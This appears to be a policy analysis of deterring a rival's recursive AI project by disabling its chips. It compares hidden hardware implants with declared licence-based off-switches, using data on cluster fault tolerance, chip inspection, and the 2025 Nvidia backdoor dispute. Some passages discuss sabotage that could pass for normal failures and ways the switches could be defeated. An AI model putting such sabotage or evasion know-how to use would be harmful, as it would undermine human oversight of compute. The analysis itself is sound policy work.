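Suppose the owner has computing power *N* and the project needs *M*. Implants that disable a share *f* of the owner's computing power stop the project only if

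*f* > 1 − *M* / *N*.

To stop a project that needs half of its owner's computing power, the implants must disable more than half of that power, and for a project that needs only a tenth, they must disable more than nine tenths. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly in 2025 between research and serving its customers. A company in that position could lose half its chips and continue its research at full speed by cutting off its customers, provided the remaining chips suited the work.

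Owners also use different makes of chip. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, largely because of its TPUs, the accelerators it designs itself. Implants in Nvidia's chips would not affect these. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports the research firm IDC's estimates for China's data-centre accelerator market in the first half of the year. Even if somebody had altered every Nvidia chip sold there in that period, about two thirds of the market would have been unaffected.

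Market share probably understates how much damage implants in Nvidia chips could do, though. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese companies still train their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips. A company that lost those chips would have to adapt its software to another maker's chips and might have far less computing power afterwards.

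A recursion may also be harder to stop than a single training run. It would consist largely of many copies of an AI doing research in parallel, and if half the chips failed, the copies on the other half could carry on. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI already used most of its research computing for experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

The delay from partial sabotage is easy to estimate if progress is proportional to computing power and the owner can't replace what it loses. If the recursion has *R* weeks of work left when the implants disable a share *f* of its chips, the delay is

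*R* × *f* / (1 − *f*).

If a project has eight weeks left, disabling 20 per cent of its chips delays it by two weeks, disabling half delays it by eight weeks, and disabling 90 per cent delays it by 72 weeks. So a saboteur who reaches only some of the chips may gain very little time.

### How quickly large projects recover

Operators of large clusters get constant practice at recovering from failures. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs. Each day the job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers, and hardware caused 78 per cent of them. It still spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on useful training.

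Meta's engineers expect a failure every 18 minutes when training on around 100,000 GPUs. Restarting the whole job took up to 10 minutes, which could leave only 44 per cent of the time for training. They divided the GPUs into groups of several thousand, each training on part of the data. When a machine fails, its group drops out and the others continue. The failed group then loads a current copy of the model and rejoins. This cut the pause to three minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80 per cent.

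ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has also kept training jobs running despite frequent failures. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 44,000 failures across the company's training jobs in three months, or nearly 500 a day. Over three months, one job on 9,600 GPUs still did useful work 97 per cent of the time. By contrast, *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, reports that failures once took up 56 per cent of the time Meta spent training its OPT-175B model.

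Training progress is particularly well protected because engineers regularly save checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model from which they can resume. *PHOENIX* (2026) reports that very large jobs typically save a checkpoint every 100 training steps, with each step taking about 20 seconds. At that rate, even if every chip failed at once, the owner would lose at most about 33 minutes of training. ByteDance can save a checkpoint after every step while slowing its training by less than 1 per cent.

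But these methods are meant to handle the loss of a few machines at a time. *PHOENIX* warns that failures can come in bursts, and Wan and colleagues say that a job using tens of thousands of GPUs has too few spare machines to replace them all. If implants destroyed most of a company's accelerators on the same day, the company would still have its model but might have nothing to run it on. The delay would then depend on how soon it could get other chips.

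An American company could probably replace lost chips fairly soon. The world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s by January 2026, so a company that lost 100,000 would need less than 1 per cent of that total. Epoch AI estimates that five American cloud companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s. Most of this capacity is already in use because demand for AI chips exceeds supply, but the government could order cloud companies to give priority to a project it considered vital.

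China would have more trouble. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are about a third of its computing power, it had around 2 million at the end of 2025, and losing 100,000 would cut that by about 5 per cent. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, but the US government could try to stop them in a crisis. The same implants might therefore delay a Chinese project for months and an American one for weeks.

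### Failures that could hide sabotage

Chips fail often enough that an owner might not notice a few deliberate faults. *ReviveMoE* cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates between 2 and 5 per cent a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the supplier. At those rates, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would have 2,000 failures in a good month and 5,000 in a bad one. Sabotaging 3,000 chips in a good month could therefore pass for bad luck, as some of Stuxnet's damage might have. But an owner who can cope with 5,000 failures in a bad month could cope with that sabotage too. Sabotage large enough to stop the project would look very different from normal wear.

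Chips that give wrong answers without reporting an error, a problem called silent data corruption, are harder to deal with. Wan and colleagues explain that in a large training job, one machine's bad result can spread to every other machine when they combine their work. In one case, ByteDance needed more than eight hours of testing to find the GPUs responsible. At Meta, seven servers caused 37 interruptions from numerical errors, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one of them, engineers traced the problem to 32 wrong numbers among the model's 2 trillion.

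This kind of sabotage could in principle do more harm than the same number of dead chips, because the owner might save corrupted checkpoints for some time before noticing and have to go back to a much older one. But Meta and ByteDance both found the faulty machines, and Meta built a tool that runs the same training on different servers and compares the results. Neither company has reported what would happen if thousands of machines corrupted data at once, which is the largest gap in the evidence about recovery.

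### Relying on a weapon that nobody can test

Meta can test its defences by deliberately causing failures in training jobs, but a foreign government has no safe way to test implants on a rival's cluster. To check a tool that finds faulty servers, Salpekar and colleagues caused about 1,500 failures in dozens of training jobs. The tool identified the right server 97.8 per cent of the time and narrowed the search to a few candidates in the remaining cases.

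The saboteur could test altered chips in its own laboratory. If an implant has to work at least 90 per cent of the time, 29 successes in a row would be enough to rule out a lower rate with 95 per cent confidence. But those tests would show only that the implant can disable a chip, not how many altered chips the rival has, which project they serve, or how fast its engineers can replace them. The implant might also fail when used with equipment or software that the saboteur has never seen.

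The remaining doubts compound. Suppose a government thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its implants are in the right project, a 70 per cent chance that they would then disable enough of it, and a 70 per cent chance that the damage would last. Together, these give it only a 34 per cent chance of stopping the project. Deterring a rival whose prize is four times its possible loss takes an 80 per cent chance, so each figure would have to be about 93 per cent. A saboteur who had altered nearly every accelerator on the market could be fairly sure of the first two, but such widespread implants would also be the easiest to discover.

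MIRI suggests that an escalation ladder is useful partly because a state unsure whether its milder methods will work can try them and see whether it needs to go further. Implants are poorly suited to this because trying one could expose the rest. The rival's engineers also have good evidence that they can recover from hardware failures, because they do it every day. They may well tell their government that sabotage would delay the project by a few weeks.

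### Finding altered chips

Endres Puschner, Steffen Becker and colleagues carried out a public test of chip inspection in 2023. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, they had the design files and finished examples of four chips. They couldn't alter the finished chips, so a "red team" made small changes to the design files. A "blue team" then looked for differences between the files and images of the chips, without knowing what had changed or where.

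The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. It found every change on the three chips with structures of 90, 65 and 40 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and missed three subtle ones on the 28-nanometre chip. It also raised 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, the small blocks of circuitry that carry out logical operations. Puschner calls this rate, about one in 3,000, very good. On a chip with a billion cells, the same rate would give the inspectors more than 300,000 false alarms to check. Leading accelerators also have much finer structures than any of these four chips, so the detection rate may not apply to them.

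Inspectors also need a lot of equipment and information. The Bochum researchers treated each chip chemically and mechanically and took thousands of electron microscope images, and on the smallest chip a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. The work requires advanced laboratory equipment and qualified experts, according to the study's abstract, posted by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR (2022)). Most importantly, the researchers had the design files to compare the chips with. Nvidia could use this method to check the factories that make its chips, but a Chinese customer would not normally have Nvidia's designs.

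Inspecting a chip this way ruins it, so an owner can inspect only a sample, but a small sample may be enough. If half of a company's accelerators contain implants, five chosen at random have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one that does. If nearly all of them contain implants, almost any chip chosen will have one. Putting implants in more chips would make the sabotage more likely to stop a project, but also more likely to appear in an inspector's sample. Inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration, and if their method can't detect it in one chip, inspecting four more will probably not help.

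### Who could reach whose hardware

American companies design most of the leading accelerators, and factories in Taiwan make them. If any government could put implants in a rival's accelerators, it would most likely be the United States, but it would need help from companies whose exports could collapse if anybody found out. China would have to work through a supply chain it doesn't control.

America's access to Chinese AI projects is shrinking. In *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says the company had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the United States restricted exports. By the time President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips there, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips. Semiconductor Engineering reports that Huawei has moved production of its accelerators from Taiwan's TSMC to the Chinese manufacturer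 SMIC. Huawei also used to depend on South Korean memory but seems to have developed its own, which leaves fewer foreign parts in its chips.

Chinese companies that distrust American chips can buy safer Chinese ones, but this independence leaves them with much less computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI says the share could stay around 1 per cent through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

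China's best route into American data centres is through older, cheaper chips. *Taking on the World's Factory*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, says that China trails in the most advanced chips but dominates the market for those of 28 nanometres and above, which go into most products other than AI. The memo warns that China could build defects or vulnerabilities into this hardware and paralyse American infrastructure in a crisis, but offers no evidence that it has done so. Puschner and colleagues tested their detection method on chips of these sizes, so American inspectors would have a better chance of finding a Chinese implant than Chinese inspectors would of finding one in the latest accelerator, though the Americans would have vastly more devices to check.

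Chinese implants in a data centre's power or cooling equipment could stop the accelerators without damaging them. The owner might then recover by replacing a much cheaper part, if it had a spare. But the security lead whom Harris and Harris interviewed guessed that replacing one key component could take six months or more. The FAS memo proposes a database of products containing Chinese chips, which would help owners find other affected equipment once they knew about one faulty component.

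For deterrence to be mutual, each side must be able to stop the other's project, though the two can use different weapons. Implants would probably give the United States more of this ability than China. The United States could get implants into the accelerators themselves, and China has less spare computing power. Epoch AI calculates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply of chips. China would have to make up the difference with hacking, insiders or open attack.

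The imbalance could also reverse. If Chinese laboratories move their most advanced training to domestic accelerators before anyone attempts a recursion, any American implants will be in chips that no longer matter much. American data centres might still depend on Chinese components because, according to the FAS memo, it is impossible to keep Chinese products out of the American market entirely.

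## How governments treat suspected backdoors and open off-switches

At the end of July 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, including a hidden off-switch, in the H20, an AI chip sold to China that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. The dispute shows how a powerful state behaves when it says it suspects that its AI chips contain backdoors. It doesn't show how a government responds to a threat of sabotage, because the US government never said it had altered the chips and made no demand.

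### The accusation and the denial

The accusation came while Congress was considering a plan to track chips openly. In May 2025, House members introduced a bill to stop smugglers from taking advanced accelerators to China. The U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) originally gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that the chips covered by the bill have a way to verify their location. A July revision, the U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), offered a choice of methods, including regular on-site audits, certification by an American company that controls the chips, and "ping-based" checks.

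In a ping-based check, a trusted server times how long a chip takes to reply to a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes a thousandth of a second must have come from within about 150 kilometres. None of the methods named in the draft would turn a chip off.

According to a press report quoted by Schneier, the Chinese regulator said that American AI experts had "revealed" remote shutdown as well as location tracking in Nvidia's chips. The regulator may have mistaken proposals for future chips for descriptions of existing ones, or chosen to treat them that way. The timing also matters because, as PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* notes, the summons came after Washington had lifted its restrictions on the H20, so the chips were about to compete with Chinese ones again.

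Nvidia replied in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post in which its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the company published the post in English and Chinese and urged American policymakers to drop their proposals for tracking or disabling chips. Nvidia was therefore using the post both to reassure its Chinese customers and to lobby Congress.

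Nvidia's denial is only weak evidence, because a company that had installed backdoors would deny it too. A deliberate lie is less likely because Nvidia would lose a lot if somebody proved it wrong. But the company can vouch for its own designs more easily than for what happens to its chips in other companies' factories, and it might not know about an implant someone else added.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's post, was also "skeptical" of the accusation because the regulator had given so little detail. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, writes about openly declared switches, but notes that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. A Chinese data centre that feared remote shutdown could cut its outside connections. That would not rule out every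 kind of implant, but it makes the specific allegation less worrying for a well-guarded project.

### Tracking rules and smuggling in late 2026

A House committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, despite Nvidia's objections (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). The new text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to act and still lets it choose the method. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expects the bill to add work for the equivalent of ten full-time officials, a small staff for tracking chips around the world, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Laiba Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill should require random inspections instead of "periodic" ones, because an owner who knows the date can move the evidence.

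The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, a member of the association, seems to have been more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview with Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, who remembers the company's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

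By the end of November 2026, Nvidia had announced a tracking requirement of its own. "Neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove to American auditors which chips they have and where. Bloomberg saw this as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The software covers just over 100,000 GPUs so far. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell China from Malaysia.

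Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee he believed that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his written testimony, he said that he had not believed a customer called Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia was still investigating (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). The committee had authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he refused to appear on 17 December.

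The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed the chip bills the same day, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal says in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach three of them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The three are the Chip Security Act, an 18-month ban on sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and limits on exports of chip-making machines. None of them was law in early December.

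Location records would help a saboteur, because nobody can predict where a given chip will end up. But a smuggler has no reason to run the location software, so the records would miss the chips most likely to be in a secret Chinese project. Every new tracking rule also gives Beijing another reason to suspect that American chips send information to Washington.

### What the suspicion changed

American export controls had begun to cut Nvidia's sales in China before the summons, and Beijing had its own reasons to build up Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Either policy would have reduced purchases of Nvidia chips even without the backdoor scare, so Nvidia's loss of market share in China is weak evidence that the scare hurt its sales.

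The summons came just as H20 purchases became legal again, but that timing doesn't show whether the government feared sabotage or wanted an excuse to protect its chip industry. With either motive, it would have reason to speak up before its companies bought and installed the chips.

Chinese buyers' behaviour afterwards is more informative, and it suggests that Beijing did not firmly believe Washington could switch off Nvidia's chips. If it had, its most urgent task would have been to remove them from its most important AI projects. Yet Chinese companies were still training their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia hardware in 2026. Buyers were still paying smugglers for more of it, and Faisal reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in China in its latest quarter from less advanced chips. Some of these companies may have taken a risk that their government disliked, but Beijing could presumably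 have stopped its leading laboratories from training on chips it thought Washington could disable.

Beijing also protested in July 2026 against a plan in Congress to restrict supplies by putting the three bills in the defence package (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If it were certain that American accelerators contained kill switches, it would have less reason to mind losing them, though it may have been objecting mainly to the limits on chip-making machines.

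Comparing Nvidia with another American maker of accelerators, such as AMD, would better isolate the effect of suspicion. Export controls and Chinese industrial policy affect both companies, but the regulator accused only Nvidia. If, hypothetically, Nvidia's sales in China fell by 60 per cent and AMD's by 50 per cent, suspicion might explain about ten points of Nvidia's decline. That estimate would be too low if Chinese buyers had become wary of all American chips.

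The suspicion probably gave Beijing more leverage over its own companies, which had commercial reasons to prefer Nvidia. A warning about national security is harder to ignore than a request to support Huawei. So the suspicion most plausibly sped up a change of supplier that Beijing already wanted.

There is no sign that the suspicion restrained any AI project. The regulator questioned a vendor about its products and did not ask any laboratory to do less research. Washington responded to Volt Typhoon in a similar way, by hunting for the hackers. The suspicion could hardly have encouraged restraint, because nobody had told China what it must avoid doing to keep its chips working.

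### How a declared off-switch would work

A declared off-switch is a way to disable a chip with its owner's knowledge that the switch exists. Petrie proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each accelerator. Each block performs a simple operation the chip needs, such as addition or routing data, but only while the block has permission.

To get permission, a block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to an authoriser. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key and sends it back as a licence. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance of operations. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops working when none remains. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a chip that has never had a licence will not run.

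This arrangement avoids the difficulty of sending an "off" signal to a hidden chip, because the authoriser stops a project by refusing to renew its licences. A smuggled accelerator would be useless to a buyer who couldn't get a licence.

The large number of blocks is meant to protect the switch from tampering. An owner would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits they control. One block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, just 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

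Petrie designed the switch mainly to stop a secret billion-dollar project by a non-state group, and treats a government openly trying to unlock its chips as a more ambitious test. MAIM would need a switch that passes the harder test, because it is meant to deter a rival government that has the chips in its own buildings and can spend far more than a billion dollars unlocking them.

The length of a licence also matters, because a refusal to renew it takes effect only when it expires. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection would not shut down innocent users. If a recursion has eight weeks of work left, refusing to renew a three-day licence would stop it with more than seven weeks to go, but a three-month licence could let it finish.

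The switch described so far also can't detect whether chips are running a recursion or a chatbot, so the authoriser would still need spies or inspectors to learn when to refuse authorisation. Petrie suggests that later versions could license only approved models or workloads and keep a record of what the chips had computed. If that worked, a state could tie the threat directly to a red line.

All this exists only as a design. Somebody would have to persuade the leading chip designers to include the blocks, and bringing the chips to market would then take years. Petrie also proposes a firmware version as the quickest route, but warns that a skilled attacker might defeat it at a single point. Existing chips would be unaffected. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, if every new chip had a switch and nobody retired an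 old one, chips with switches would provide half of the total after ten months and three quarters after twenty. But a project could still run on the older chips alone.

### Who would hold the keys

Petrie leaves open who should authorise use, but mentions national regulators or the members of an international agreement. Several parties could also share control if a licence required signatures from more than one of them. This is the closest published mechanism to the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* of off-switches held jointly by rival states.

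"Jointly" could mean very different things. If *n* parties each hold a key and a licence needs *k* signatures, the chips stop when at least *n* − *k* + 1 parties refuse to sign, and a thief must steal *k* keys to run them without permission.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop the chips | Keys a thief must steal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |

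If the United States and China each held a key and one signature was enough, China could license its own chips even if the United States refused. Each country could stop the other's project on its own only if both signatures were required. That arrangement would come closer to MAIM's goal of mutual vulnerability than any use of implants, because both sides would know about the threat and neither would have to break into anything.

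It would also give each country power over the other's ordinary AI services. Washington might withhold signatures during a trade dispute, and Beijing could do the same in response. Both would be reluctant to start this for fear of losing their own chips, but the United States would be more reluctant. It has far more AI computing power than China, so it would lose much more in a complete shutdown, whereas a country that was losing the race might welcome one.

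### Comparing the two as threats

A declared switch largely meets the conditions that a hidden implant fails. A state can name it in a threat, and the rival can check that it works. The two governments could test it by letting the licences on a few chips lapse, which would reveal nothing the rival didn't already know. The state can also reassure a rival that complies by continuing to renew its licences. If the state later refuses to renew them, the owner will know who stopped the chips and can ask what would restart them.

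| | Declared off-switch | Hidden implant |
|---|---|---|
| **Naming it in a threat** | Costs nothing | Invites a search |
| **Proof that it works** | Inspection or a test | Using it, which may expose it |
| **Rival's consent** | Needed, unless the rival has no good alternative | Not needed |
| **How a rival escapes** | Uses other chips or defeats the switch | Finds the implants or replaces the chips |
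| **Reassurance after compliance** | Regular licences | A promise the rival can't check |
| **Current state** | Design on paper | No public evidence of use as a deterrent |

The declared switch's great weakness is that the rival has to accept it. The probability *a* that the rival believes the threat could be close to 1, so deterrence would depend almost entirely on *s*, which here is the chance that the rival can get around the switch. If the rival's prize is four times its possible loss, as in the earlier example, the switch would deter it only if *s* stayed below 20 per cent. For a country with many older accelerators or a good domestic supplier, *s* could easily be higher.

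An off-switch that leaves the chips undamaged deters a little less than an implant that destroys them, because the rival has less to lose. But it also gives the rival less reason to retaliate, and refusing a licence under rules both sides accepted looks less like an attack than ruining a data centre does.

A country could consent to off-switches as part of an agreement, or because it had no better chips to buy. American policy is making the second kind of consent harder to get from China. The United States can't threaten to switch off chips it doesn't sell, and Congress is preparing to ban sales of the best ones to China. Faisal also reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s there. Export controls reduce China's computing power directly, which may matter more to Washington than being able to interrupt it later, but they also encourage China to build alternatives that would make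 a switch useless.

A hidden implant doesn't require the rival's consent, so it is most appealing against a rival that would never accept a declared off-switch. But that rival is probably also the most suspicious of foreign hardware. China's regulator, for example, summoned the supplier over an unproven allegation.

### Objections to declared switches

Nvidia objects that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology", and compares them to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Declaring the switch addresses the part of its complaint about controls that work "without user knowledge and consent", but buyers who know about the switch may still choose other chips. The best reply is that openness lets the buyer judge the risk and negotiate over who controls the switch. That may satisfy a country that gets the same power over its rival's chips, but is unlikely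 to satisfy one that gets nothing in return.

Nvidia also calls kill switches a gift to hackers and a single point of failure. Petrie's thousands of blocks protect only against attacks on the chip itself. A thief who stole the signing keys could license any chip without tampering with the blocks. Someone who destroyed every copy of the keys could permanently disable all the chips that relied on them, which would be far worse than anything a cautious saboteur would attempt.

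Petrie proposes splitting control among several parties, using different keys for different batches of chips, and keeping encrypted backups in several places. These measures help, but there is a tradeoff between preventing theft and preventing the loss of keys. If the chips require all five of five keys, a thief has to steal all five, but an attacker can stop the chips by destroying one key and its backups. More backups make that attack harder but give thieves more places to look. Requiring any three of the five keys is a compromise, but then no single country could veto a rival's project.

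Nvidia's example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but let the government recover the keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and Nvidia says the backdoor undermined users' confidence. The comparison is imperfect because the Clipper Chip gave the government access to people's messages, whereas an off-switch should reveal nothing about what a chip is computing. Petrie admits, though, that the switch would have to send out about 10 kilobytes to request a licence, which could worry the owner of a data centre that is supposed to have no outside connection. The Clipper Chip also offers some support for openness, since researchers knew the backdoor existed and could look for its faults.

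A switch might also fail by accident. Nvidia points out that its GPUs are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems, where a mistaken shutdown could kill people. A government could reduce this danger by requiring switches only in large data-centre accelerators. Petrie thinks that chip designers can prevent faulty blocks with the methods they already use for other circuits, but nobody has tested this on a real accelerator.

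Finally, somebody in the supply chain could add a hidden backdoor that bypassed or misused the declared switch. Petrie recommends auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes. A state that had also put implants in the chips would have to either risk the inspectors finding them or refuse the inspections, and refusing would give its rival good reason to believe an accusation like the one China made in 2025.
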